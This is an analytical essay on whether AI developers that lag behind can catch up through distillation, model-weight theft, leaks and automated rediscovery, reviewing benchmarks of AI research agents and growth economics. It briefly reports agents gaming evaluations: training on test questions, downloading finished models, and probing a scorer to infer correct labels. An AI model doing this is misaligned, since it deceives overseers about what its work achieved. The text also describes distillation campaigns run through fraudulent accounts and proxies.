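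But a distilled model does not give the follower the means to go further. R1's answers contain examples of good reasoning, but not the design of the rewards, the training problems or the discovery that small models were a dead end. A follower that wants to surpass the teacher has no stronger model to collect answers from. Guo and colleagues concluded that further advances may still need stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

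About ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024) had distilled o1-mini into an open model that solved 13 of 30 AIME problems. O1-preview, the early version of o1, solved 12, but o1-mini itself solved 21. In *O1 Replication Journey*, they warned that a distilled model can't surpass the model it learns from, and that researchers who depend on distillation may not develop the skill to make their own advances. Yang Xiaokai had a similar worry about countries that find imitation too easy.

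A follower could get past this limit by using distillation to get close to the leader and then continuing with its own training. Guo and colleagues expected that reinforcement learning would substantially improve their distilled models. If the teacher is good at AI research, some of that skill may also pass to the student, and the follower can then use the student to work on the missing techniques.

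### The dispute over Chinese developers

American companies and security agencies say that Chinese developers already rely on distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list and described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. It said the companies hid their requests by sending them through resellers and a grey market of proxies.

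*US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that China threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models. Martindale also notes that a developer can buy conversations with a model from third parties, which is harder to stop than requesting them from the model directly.

Anthropic objects to the false accounts and to the breach of its terms and regional restrictions, not to distillation itself. It calls distillation a legitimate and widely used method, and leading developers use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Even so, Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

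The American agencies say that DeepSeek targeted the reasoning abilities of American models to train R1 and V3, the model family R1 came from. Guo and colleagues write that they trained V3's base model only on web pages and e-books. They acknowledge that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, but say they did not include those answers on purpose. Both accounts could be true, because Guo and colleagues are describing the first stage of training and the agencies' accusation is about the finished models.

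Guo and colleagues also tested their method on a base model released in August 2024, before o1 existed, so it could not have learned o1's reasoning from the web. With their method, the model scored 22.3% on AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version of the same model. The method therefore works without o1's outputs, though those outputs may still have helped R1.

Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the research institute Ai2, thinks constant distillation is a large part of how open models keep up. But in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026), he expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows, because a model then learns more from its own experience than from a teacher.

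Anthropic's *2028* (2026) goes further than Lambert. It argues that Chinese developers are close to the frontier because of talent, loopholes in chip controls and distillation that extracts "the innovations of American companies", and that closing off both chips and distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it sells the models in question and campaigns for tighter export controls.

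Anthropic's wording also blurs the difference between acquiring Claude's abilities and acquiring the innovations that produced it. Claude's answers carry its abilities but contain few of those innovations. Extracted reasoning may give a follower clues about how Claude was trained, but the follower still has to reconstruct the methods. Distillation probably explains part of how quickly Chinese models have approached American ones on tests, but it does not explain techniques that Chinese developers invented, such as GRPO.

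### Leaks and models that stay inside

Some people doubt that any of these secrets will last. Lambert writes that AI researchers in Silicon Valley trade their companies' latest technical secrets with friends, and that the industry accepts this. Secrets leak in other industries too. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally knew the detailed workings of a new product or process within about a year. If everything leaks, a follower can mostly copy, and how hard the secrets are to rediscover matters much less.

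But a one-year delay before techniques leak puts the follower further behind when the leader is moving faster. The leader in the earlier example has 100 techniques and finds 30 a year. If each technique leaks after a year, the follower is 30 techniques behind. Once automation doubles the leader's pace, the same delay leaves the follower 60 behind. Leaks would have to speed up as much as research does to keep the gap from growing.

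Followers also need time to put a technique to use after learning about it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to track how ideas spread, and finds that the most common lag between firms averages 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. AI moves much faster, but some delay is unavoidable. Epoch AI points out that even a follower that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own version, while the leader kept improving.

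A leader can also withhold its best models from competitors. In April 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. That made distillation harder for everyone else, but competitors still learned from the announcement that such a model was possible. They would not have had even that clue if Anthropic had used the model only for its own research and said nothing.

Keeping a model internal also denies followers a legitimate-looking way to speed up their work. Anthropic says that Chinese developers use American models as tools for their own AI research, as well as distilling them. A leader gives up revenue by withholding a model, so it may not do so for long. Until the model is released, a follower without a spy or an insider who leaks has to rediscover its techniques blind.

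## How well AI agents redo known research

If a follower gets no help from the leader, its progress depends on how well its automated researchers do without clues. Several groups have tested AI agents on techniques and results that people had already found, so they could check the agents' work against a known answer. Some groups also varied how much the agents knew about the answer in advance.

### Hints in the NanoGPT speedrun

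*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) is based on a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants try to set the record for the fastest training of a small language model, with 124 million weights, to a fixed standard of text prediction on eight Nvidia H100 chips. In about a year, they cut the record from 45 minutes to less than three. At least one of their techniques, the Muon optimiser, also works on much larger models. An optimiser is the rule for adjusting the weights at each step of training.

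The benchmark has 19 tasks. In each, the agent gets the training code behind one record and tries to match the next record. The score is the share of the human speed-up that the agent recovers. For example, if one record took ten minutes and the next took eight, an agent that gets the time down to nine minutes scores 50%.

An agent may also get a hint about what the next record-holder changed. The three kinds of hint are pseudocode (an outline of the new code), a description in words, and a short text in the style of a research paper. Zhao and colleagues tried four models, each with five methods of searching for a solution. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speed-up on average. The table gives the results for OpenAI's o3-mini, the strongest of the four with hints, and for DeepSeek's R1. The ranges cover the five search methods.

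| Hint | o3-mini | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | under 20% | under 20% |
| Description in words | 16–26% | 6–10% |
| Short paper | 12–25% | 9–20% |
| Pseudocode | 40–43% | 7–20% |
| All three | 24–46% | 24–41% |

These hints helped less than the theory of clues would suggest. They described techniques that worked, so an agent with a hint had no dead ends to explore, but it still failed to recover most of the speed-up. Its main difficulty was turning a description into working code. R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it attempted complicated changes and introduced bugs.

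Averaged over the search methods, o3-mini recovered about twice as much when given pseudocode as when given a description in words. Working from pseudocode is close to copying, while a description is nearer to what a follower might learn from a conference talk. For models of that generation, hints were useful mainly when they nearly gave the answer.

In most of the tasks, the agent starts from human code that already contains every earlier improvement. A follower would have to build on its own reconstructions. Zhao and colleagues also tested this, using o3-mini with all three hints. The agent recovered about 60% of the first speed-up. Starting from its own code, it then recovered about 20% of the second, compared with 60% when it started from the human code. It recovered none of the third. A follower that reconstructs each technique slightly wrong could have the same problem, although better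 models would presumably get further before their errors added up.

Newer models need less help with the code, but they still benefit from hints. *D2K-Bench* (2026) tests whether models write faster GPU kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips, when they have an expert's design to follow. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol all wrote correct kernels for all 26 tasks without the design. Across all the models, the design raised the share of kernels that were both correct and faster than a set threshold, at each of the three thresholds used.

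### Newer models with only one clue

*Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published by the AI company Prime Intellect in August 2026, comes closer to a follower's situation. The company ran 18 newer models on a different track of the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants try to reach the target in as few training steps as possible and can change little apart from the optimiser and its settings. The agents started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human entry needed 2,600. They had no internet access and knew nothing about the human entry except that a better method existed.

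| Model | Share of the gap closed after one day | Share closed by the best run | Length of that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Prime Intellect made at least three attempts with most models and continued only each model's most promising attempt after the first day. The final figures therefore show how well a model can do on a good attempt, and they partly reflect how long it ran. Two attempts by the same model typically differed by about 54 steps after a day, or 8% of the gap, but the difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 is much too large to be luck. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, did nearly as well as Opus 5, so a follower may not need to steal a model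 to do this kind of work.

None of the agents found a fundamentally new method. Nearly all came up with the same winning ideas, which resembled published ones. The stronger models did better because they ran their experiments more carefully. Weaker models abandoned an idea after one bad result or mistook a bug in their code for evidence against it, while Fable 5 and Opus 5 repeated borderline tests and returned to rejected ideas after other parts of the recipe had changed. Knowing that a better method exists should encourage that kind of persistence, but every agent had this knowledge, so the experiment cannot show how much it helped.

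Three months earlier, Prime Intellect had run two agents on the same track with access to other contestants' public work. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950, both fewer than the human record of 2,990 at the time. Opus 4.7 built its best version on methods that a human contestant had posted, and it found one of these only because a restart led it to check for new entries. In a separate run, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the starting point.

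GPT-5.5 got down to 2,950 steps in the May experiment, when it could read other people's methods, and to 3,234 in August, when it could not. Most of this difference could come from the larger budget in May rather than from the advantage of copying over rediscovery. The May agents used about 14,000 chip-hours in total over two weeks, and people stepped in about 100 times. GPT-5.5's best run in August used about 200 chip-hours.

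A third test, NanoGPT-Bench from the startup Intology, produced a much lower figure. It gives agents eight H100s for about 2.7 days without internet access and measures how much of five months of human progress they recover. In May 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest* listed Claude Opus 4.6 first, with 9.3% (Doroshenko, 2026). NanoGPT-Bench's rules, models and time limits all differ from Prime Intellect's, so the gap between 9% and 82% does not measure how much agents improved over the summer.

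### Published papers and mathematical problems

The speedrun covers one narrow problem. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could reproduce the results of 20 papers from a leading machine learning conference, writing the code from scratch. The agents could use the internet but not the authors' code. The papers' authors helped divide the task into 8,316 small requirements that an attempt either meets or fails.

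The best agent at the time, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%. On three of the papers, OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%, while machine learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours of work, counting the best of three attempts. When Starace and colleagues graded only whether the code looked right, without running it, o1 scored 43.4% across the benchmark. Those scores date from April 2025 and probably say little about current agents. The human result is still useful because it shows that copying from a publication can take a lot of work, even for a skilled follower. The experts had the complete paper, with clarifications from its authors, and after two days they had still met less than half of the requirements.

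AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, works without a paper to follow. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic scorer runs each version, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. Google DeepMind tried it on about 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it for about 20%.

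When AlphaEvolve matched earlier solutions, it rediscovered them in a sense, although its language model may have read about some of them. Recall alone does not explain the solutions that were better than any people knew, because the model can't have read those. But AlphaEvolve could score an attempt automatically and usually cheaply, whereas a developer working on a large model may have to pay for a long training run to learn whether a technique helps.

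### Agents that train other models

Post-training turns a raw language model into a useful assistant, and developers keep many of their methods secret. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent ten hours on a single H100 GPU to post-train a small raw model for one target test. In March 2026, the best agent's models averaged 23.2%, while the post-trained versions released by the original developers averaged 51.1%.

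Scores have risen quickly. Clark, in *Import AI 468*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had managed 9.9% in September 2025, and that by August 2026 Opus 5 scored 34.1% and Fable 5 scored 41.8%. Intology's research software, Locus, raised Opus 5's score to 44.7%. In an extended version of the test, with more than 4,000 chip-hours, Locus produced models that beat the developer's own release of one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but he says that PostTrainBench's creators checked the standard Locus results.)

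The averages hide large differences between skills. In *TrainExplorer* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol started from another Qwen model with about 4 billion weights and raised its average score from 4.5% to 36.5%, compared with 44.8% for the developer's release. The agent's version scored higher than the release on a test of calling software functions (93.5% to 84.0%) but much lower on open-ended conversation (13.6% to 49.2%). The comparison also favours the agent, because it can train for one test at a time while the developer's model has to handle them all.

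Agents on this benchmark mostly use known methods. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes their work as finding data, choosing a recipe, training and repeating. They need a recipe that scores well, but it doesn't have to be the developer's. This may be enough for a follower, who can close the gap in ability without using the leader's techniques.

*PostTrainBench* reports that some agents cheated by training on the test questions or by downloading a finished model instead of training their own. An agent that downloads a finished model has not rediscovered anything, though a follower might be happy to have the model.

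The results from Anthropic's automated researchers look more like invention. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker, less accurate one. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if trained on correct labels. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

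Many of the agents' methods combined published parts in new ways. One method used an established technique to look for a direction in the model's internal activity that separates true from false answers, then made random changes to the model and kept those that made its answers more consistent. Wen and colleagues found most of the methods intuitive but called a few "alien". So agents can go beyond known methods when they have a clear score to improve.

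The difference between 0.97 and 0.23 overstates how much better the agents were. The humans only tuned existing methods, while the agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents abused this by training with many random starting points and keeping the luckiest, or by changing one answer and watching the score to work out the correct labels. The best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but a second one worked only on mathematics. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which was within the noise.

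Wen and colleagues also tested vague clues. Agents that each started with a different broad research direction improved faster and finished higher than agents that chose their own, which soon converged on a few directions. Giving the agents a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance worked much worse. The most specific hint helped most in Zhao and colleagues' test, but that hint described something that worked, whereas many of Claude's ideas were wrong. A follower should probably be more cautious about a detailed rumour of the leader's methods than about a vague one, because a detailed rumour can waste more of its time if it is wrong.

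### Recall and rediscovery

The main problem with all these tests is that the answer may be in the model's training data. That data covers a large part of the public internet, including the speedrun's records, research papers and discussions of both. Even without hints or internet access, an agent may reproduce a solution from its training, or enough of one to narrow its search.

The agents in Zhao and colleagues' test did so badly that recall of published research cannot have helped them much. Recall is a bigger concern for the newer models in Prime Intellect's test, where the winning ideas all resembled published ones. Those models also had different training cut-off dates, so some of the difference in their results may come from what was in their training data.

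*Following the Crowd* (Zampa, 2026) looks for signs that AI research agents depend on existing literature. It uses an open project in which agents write complete economics papers and another language model ranks them by comparing pairs. The study measures how closely each paper's abstract resembles its nearest neighbours among 1.7 million economics abstracts, which shows whether the paper belongs to a crowded or sparse area of research.

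AI-written papers did better in crowded areas. An increase of one standard deviation in crowding was associated with 45 more Elo points (95% confidence interval 7 to 83). Elo is a rating system from chess, in which a 45-point lead gives about a 56% chance of winning. For human-written papers, the increase was 11 points and not clearly different from zero. The human papers came from top journals and were rated 480 points higher on average, a gap much larger than the gain associated with crowding.

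If agents depend on literature in this way, a leader's secret techniques should be harder for them to redo than published ones. But Zampa's evidence is thin. He had only 41 human papers, and his direct test of whether crowding mattered more for AI-written papers showed a clear difference on one rating scale and an uncertain one on the other. The judge was a language model and may simply have rated familiar topics higher. AI research may also differ from economics, because an agent can often run an experiment to check an unfamiliar idea.

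One small result from Zhao and colleagues supports Zampa's reading. A speedrun record relied on FlexAttention, a software tool released in August 2024, possibly too late to be in the training data for R1 and o3-mini. Giving the agents an article about the tool, with examples, did not help, and o3-mini's score fell from 10% to 6%. A secret technique would be just as unfamiliar to a follower's agents, though newer models may be better at using new information they are given.

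There is also some evidence against a large effect of recall. *FIRE-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can rediscover the findings of published research, and compares their scores on tasks from before and after each model's training cut-off. If agents relied on recall, they should do better on the earlier tasks. On the hard tasks, they did better on the later ones. The average score out of 100 rose from 15.4 before the cut-off to 24.8 after it for o4-mini, and from 22.6 to 31.0 for GPT-5. This evidence is weak because the groups of tasks were small and the cut-off dates were approximate.

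A follower doesn't care whether its agents recall a technique or work it out, as long as they find it. The distinction matters for predicting what happens with secret techniques, which are not in public text. (A stolen model might recall some of the leader's secrets if the leader had trained it on internal code and documents.)

### A clean test

An agent may recall a published finding even when a test withholds it. For example, *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) gives agents the research questions from three conference papers without the findings. But one of the papers was presented in 2025, so newer models such as GPT-5.5 may have been trained on it. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which tests whether models propose the research directions that people went on to pursue in 2026, has a stronger safeguard. Two of its six models finished training before 2026, so they cannot have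 been trained on that year's papers. But it tests only the choice of ideas, and a follower also has to make them work.

A leading AI company could run a better test with its own secrets. It would give a model the company's training code from the date the model's training data ends, then ask it to find techniques that the company's researchers discovered later and never published. The company would need to pick those techniques at random from its records, because otherwise it might choose only those that small experiments can reveal.

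Separate groups of agents would then get different amounts of information: nothing, the news that a better technique exists, the size of the improvement, a rough description, or the full method. Each group would work until it matched the original improvement or ran out of budget. The leader would then compare the computing power and time each group used with what the original discovery used, including the dead ends. Each group would need several runs, because two runs of the same model can differ a lot. A leader might not want to publish the results, since they would show competitors how easy its secrets are to find.

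Tests on public techniques only partly show how well a follower could reproduce secret ones. If a secret technique is mainly a new combination of published methods, and small experiments show whether it works, a follower with a strong model could probably recover much of the benefit. The tests provide much less evidence about techniques that have no closely related published methods or that help only at large scale.

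These results also don't show whether rediscovery takes less than three quarters of the original effort, the threshold for gaining ground in the *AI 2027* example. Fable 5 closed 82% of its gap using about 1,700 chip-hours, but Prime Intellect did not estimate what human contestants had spent to open that gap.

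## Whether rediscovery speeds the follower or wastes its effort

Suppose automated researchers can rediscover most of what a leader keeps secret. A follower that puts a stolen model to this work may still not gain ground. The argument that it will goes roughly like this:

1. The stolen model is a better researcher than the leader had when it found the techniques the follower lacks.
2. Those techniques take the follower no more effort to find than they took the leader.
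3. The follower has the chips to run enough copies of the model, and the copies do not just repeat one another's work.
4. The follower therefore covers the leader's ground in less time than the leader needed.
5. The follower therefore catches up.

Each of these steps is open to doubt, but the last is the weakest. A follower can rediscover results faster than the leader first found them and still not catch up, because the leader continues to make progress.

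### A year of research in eight months

An example with invented numbers shows what follows if every step but the last is true. Over the past year, the leader's research output rose evenly from 1 unit a month to 3 as its automated researchers improved, averaging 2 a month, or 24 for the year. The follower is exactly a year behind in techniques, so it lacks all 24 units. It now steals the leader's current model, which yields 3 units a month if the follower has as much computing power as the leader. The leader keeps finding 3 a month.

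The follower redoes the leader's year of research in eight months. It then knows what the leader knew on the day of the theft, so its time lag has fallen from twelve months to eight. But the leader has found another 24 units of technique in those eight months, so the technique gap is still 24 units.

The table also includes cases where the follower has half the leader's output, has clues that halve the effort each technique takes, or steals nothing. If it steals nothing, its own researchers improve over twelve months as the leader's did, then stay at that level.

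| Follower | Output per month | Months to redo the year (also the time lag at the end) | Technique gap at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft | 1, rising to 3 | 12 | 36 |
| Stolen model | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| No theft, half the output | 0.5, rising to 1.5 | 20 | 60 |
| Stolen model, half the output | 1.5 | 16 | 48 |
| Stolen model, half the output, clues that halve the cost | 3 | 8 | 24 |

The time lag shrinks if the follower finds more than 2 units a month, the leader's average over the year the follower is redoing. The technique gap shrinks only if the follower finds more than 3 a month, the leader's current output. At 2.4 units a month, for instance, the follower redoes the leader's year in ten months. This cuts its time lag by two months, but the technique gap grows from 24 units to 30 because the leader finds 30 more in that time.

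So the advantage comes from using today's researchers on problems that the leader solved with worse ones. If the leader had found 2 units a month all year and the stolen model also yielded 2, redoing the year's work would take the follower twelve months and the time lag would not change. The advantage runs out after eight months, when the follower reaches work that the leader did at 3 units a month. The follower's researchers are no better than the ones the leader used for that work, so the time lag stays at eight months. A leader whose research kept accelerating would do better than the one in this example.

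### What counts as waste

When a follower rediscovers a technique, two developers have spent resources on the same discovery. Any number of people can use an idea at once, so the second discovery adds almost nothing to what the world knows, as Trammell points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). In the example, the follower's eight months of research produce no technique that is new to the world.

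Even if some research is duplicated, the world wouldn't necessarily be better off with less of it. *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999) models economic growth when firms duplicate one another's research but also create benefits they cannot capture. In the model, private firms typically do too little research. The exceptions require both extremely strong duplication and a very high interest rate.

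Rediscovery wastes the follower's effort only if the follower could have made the same gain with less work another way.

If the follower could have hired someone who knew the techniques, or stolen the training recipe along with the weights, it could have had all 24 units almost at once, and nearly all of the eight months it spent on rediscovery would have been wasted. Followers that resort to rediscovery usually can't do either.

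*Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper on chip research, advises researchers not to work on innovations that will arrive anyway. Suppose each of the leader's techniques leaks after exactly a year. The follower would then receive about 13 of the 24 units in the first eight months without doing any research. If its researchers found 24 units of something else in that time, it would gain about 37 units instead of the 24 from rediscovery. This assumes that the new techniques do not depend on the missing ones or overlap with the leaked ones. It also assumes that leaks are reliable, because a follower loses time if it waits for a leak that never comes.

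A follower that doesn't know what techniques the leader has cannot really choose between rediscovery and invention. It looks for anything that improves its model, and some of what it finds will turn out to be techniques the leader already has. These can improve the follower's model as much as new ones, but a new technique has extra value because the leader may not have it.

**Having no automated researchers.** In the table, the stolen model saves four months of time lag at either level of output. A follower with half the leader's output still falls further behind with the stolen model, but less than it would have without it. The theft's value should be measured by comparing the follower with the same follower without the theft, so a growing gap with the leader doesn't show that the theft was useless.

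Rediscovery is mostly wasted effort for the world as a whole, as sceptics say, but this is harder to show for a follower that has only the weights.

### Whether old techniques are easier to find

The example assumes that an old technique is as hard to find as a new one. If researchers tend to find the easy techniques first, the follower's next year of research will be easier than the leader's.

Jones and Williams use an equation for the output of research that can also describe an AI developer:

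new techniques per month = δ × R^λ × A^φ

R is research effort, A is the number of techniques the developer already has, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplication. The exponent φ (phi) combines two opposite effects. Earlier discoveries can help with later ones, which raises φ. Economists call this standing on shoulders. Good opportunities also run out, which lowers φ.

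Suppose a leader has 100 techniques, a follower has 70, and both put in the same research effort. If φ is −1, the follower finds 43% more techniques a month than the leader, so being behind is an advantage. If φ is +1, the follower finds 30% fewer.

In most fields economists have measured, ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found falling research productivity across the industries, products and firms they studied. They calculated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

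The 18-fold rise took more than 40 years, which is about 7% a year. At that rate, a follower one year behind would have only a small advantage. It would need 3% or 4% less effort to find the average old technique than a new one, and would redo the year in about 7.7 months instead of eight.

AI techniques may get harder to find much faster than that, because a year of AI research covers more progress. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) compared the improvement in AI software with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that the software had probably improved faster, even though researchers find the easiest improvements first. If both grew steadily, each doubling of efficiency took more research than the previous one, but less than twice as much. A follower one doubling behind would then need between 50% and 100% of the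 research that the leader needs for its next doubling.

That range covers both a large advantage and almost none. Both ends are also uncertain, because efficiency is hard to measure and a count of researchers is a crude measure of effort. Suppose the effort needed to find a technique doubled over the leader's year, rising evenly from half of today's level. The 24 old units would then take as much effort as 18 new ones. The follower would redo them in six months, during which a leader still finding 3 a month would add only 18. When old techniques take less effort, both the time lag and the technique gap shrink, whereas better researchers in the first example shortened only the time lag.

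A follower could save more by skipping steps. If the leader found one training method in March and replaced it with a better one in October, the follower needs only the October method. But without a clue that the better method exists, the follower may find the March method first, just as the leader did.

Lacking some techniques also slows the follower's research. If the leader has found a way to halve the cost of training, every experiment costs the follower twice as much until it finds the same technique. The follower would benefit from looking for such techniques first.

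### Whether many researchers repeat one another

The exponent λ goes back to Jones (1995), *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier models implied that an economy with more researchers should grow faster, and Jones argued that the record of industrial economies contradicted this. His model allows for researchers getting in one another's way, which economists call stepping on toes. Doubling discoveries takes twice as many researchers if λ is 1 and four times as many if λ is 0.5. Jones and Williams mention both accidental duplication, as when two researchers independently find the same improvement in inkjet printing, and deliberate races for a patent.

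Severe duplication slows both developers but usually slows the leader more, even though people often use it as an argument against the follower. Both run thousands of copies that may all try the same thing, but the leader usually runs more, and duplication reduces what it gains from the extra ones. Suppose the follower can run half as many copies as the leader. With λ at 1, it finds 1.5 units a month and its time lag grows to 16 months, as in the table. With λ at 0.5, it finds about 2.1 units a month and its time lag falls slightly, to just over 11 months.

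Trammell thinks the usual equation is still too optimistic, because it allows research to go arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. He gives the example of a robot factory, which could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it added. People have to find, carry out and test improvements, often one after another. In his model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the means of dividing up the work and combining the results.

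This could set a minimum time for rediscovery. If the leader's year consisted of twelve rounds of experiments, each building on the last and lasting three weeks, a follower that repeated them all would need at least 36 weeks, however many copies it ran. That is slightly more than the eight months in the example. Clues would let the follower skip rounds or run several at once.

Experiments with teams of AI agents show that duplication is a problem but that developers can reduce it. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) compares one agent with four working in parallel. On a programming-contest problem, the four agents' best score was 21% higher on average, but the extra agents brought no gain in improving the training of nanochat, a small language model. Parallel agents' progress also slowed, and their score on the contest problem rose by only 1.2% over the second half of the budget.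 Letting agents communicate was not enough to prevent this, but teams did better when they periodically dropped their session histories.

*AutoScientists* (2026) also uses nanochat and reports a better result, with agents that organised themselves into teams for architecture, training schedule and optimiser. The teams needed 34 experiments to reach a level of performance that took a single agent 65. Running fewer experiments saved computing power as well as time. In another comparison, the teams found seven improvements in 93 experiments, while a single agent found none in 100.

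Specialised roles seem to matter more than shared information. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents that shared results and had different roles wrote chip programs with 1.9% to 27.5% less delay than those of agents working independently, and 1.3% to 33.9% less than those of agents that only shared results. These ranges imply that in at least one case, sharing alone did worse than working independently, perhaps because the agents all followed the same early lead.

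*AIRA_2* (2026) gives a formula for how performance rises with the number of agents and the time they have. Once there are many agents, going from 100 to 1,000 adds about as much to the formula's main term as going from 10 to 100. The researchers chose a formula with diminishing returns built in, so it isn't independent evidence that returns diminish, but it can be used to predict how quickly they do so on a particular set of tasks.

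Nobody has measured λ for thousands of automated researchers working on frontier models. Trammell proposes giving ever larger groups of agents a fixed problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time, to see when additional agents stop helping. The answer would depend on the software that coordinates the agents. A leader's technique for coordinating thousands of agents is not in the weights, so a follower would have to work it out while its own agents were still interfering with one another's work.

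### Where copies of the leader's model search

Human researchers who join a team bring different training and habits, while copies of one model have the same strengths and blind spots. Trammell writes that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this in automated research in *Beneath the Diff*. On each of four tasks, they let an agent make 500 successive rounds of changes to a machine learning system and keep the changes that improved a score. The agent continued to edit different lines of code, but when the researchers grouped the changes by purpose, the number of distinct kinds fell by 50% to 70%. The agent heavily favoured adjusting the optimiser and the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights).

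The narrowing came with inflated scores. By round 300, the agents' gains on their own score were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as their gains on separate tests. A follower that trusted such scores would overestimate how much of the leader's efficiency it had recovered.

Using several different models may not make the ideas they produce much more varied. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes a test in which models from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot and OpenAI read research papers and proposed new hypotheses. By a standard measure of diversity, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to 2.9 distinct ones, while ten from ten models amounted to only 3.6. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) finds that more capable models tend to converge more, and attributes most of the loss of diversity in groups to how the agents interact.

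Some of this evidence may overstate how similar models' outputs are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined a prominent claim that language models all give much the same answers to open-ended questions. The original researchers had compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, so much of the similarity came from the shared question. Some similarity remained after a fairer comparison. The test of hypotheses could have a similar flaw, because ten proposals for extending one paper will all resemble that paper. The results of He and colleagues are harder to explain this way, because they show variety falling over time on the same task.

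There are also ways to limit the loss of variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt was a reliable way to make answers more varied. A method by He and colleagues reduced the loss by 69% by favouring neglected kinds of change, blocking near-repeats and undoing changes that failed a separate check. Different starting directions also helped, as in the experiment by Wen and colleagues.

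Correlated search helps the follower with rediscovery, although people usually treat it as a handicap. Suppose a problem has ten possible directions, only one of which works, and nine times in ten the model picks one of the same three, each equally often. If the leader's copies of this model found the answer, it is probably in one of those three directions. The follower's copies, even without shared notes, would then need about 3.3 attempts on average to find it, compared with ten if they chose at random. If the answer lies in one of the other seven directions, they would need about 70.

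In *AI 2027*, copies of Agent-2 help OpenBrain make its breakthroughs in the month after the theft. DeepCent's copies would tend to try the same ideas, so they might find those breakthroughs more easily than a different model would. The effect is probably weaker for techniques that the leader found earlier, with other models and human researchers. The same habits also make the copies less likely to find anything the leader has missed, so running only the leader's old model is a fairly good way for a follower to repeat the leader's discoveries but a poor way to overtake it.

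### Techniques already built into the weights

The 24-unit example is too strict because it requires the follower to find every technique it lacks before it can move on. On the day of the theft, the follower's best model is as good as the leader's, even though the follower is a year behind in knowing how to build one.

How much the follower has to rediscover depends on what it wants to do next. It can read some techniques, such as most of the network's structure, from the weight file. It needs others, such as the leader's way of filtering web pages, only if it trains a new model from scratch. But it immediately needs the methods for further training.

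Suppose the follower can read 4 of the 24 units from the file, needs 12 only for a new model, and needs 8 to improve the model it has. At 3 units a month, it can rediscover those 8 in under three months and then work on improvements of its own. It can put off the other 12, but it has to rediscover most of them before it trains a successor, because a new model made with year-old methods might be worse than the stolen one.

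Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, provide some evidence that a follower could build on weights in this way. They used Claude Sonnet 5 as an automated researcher to continue training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a different Anthropic model. They wanted to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the model scored close to the released Opus 4.8 on tests of those behaviours. Published training pipelines for open models use hundreds or thousands of times as much data for this stage.

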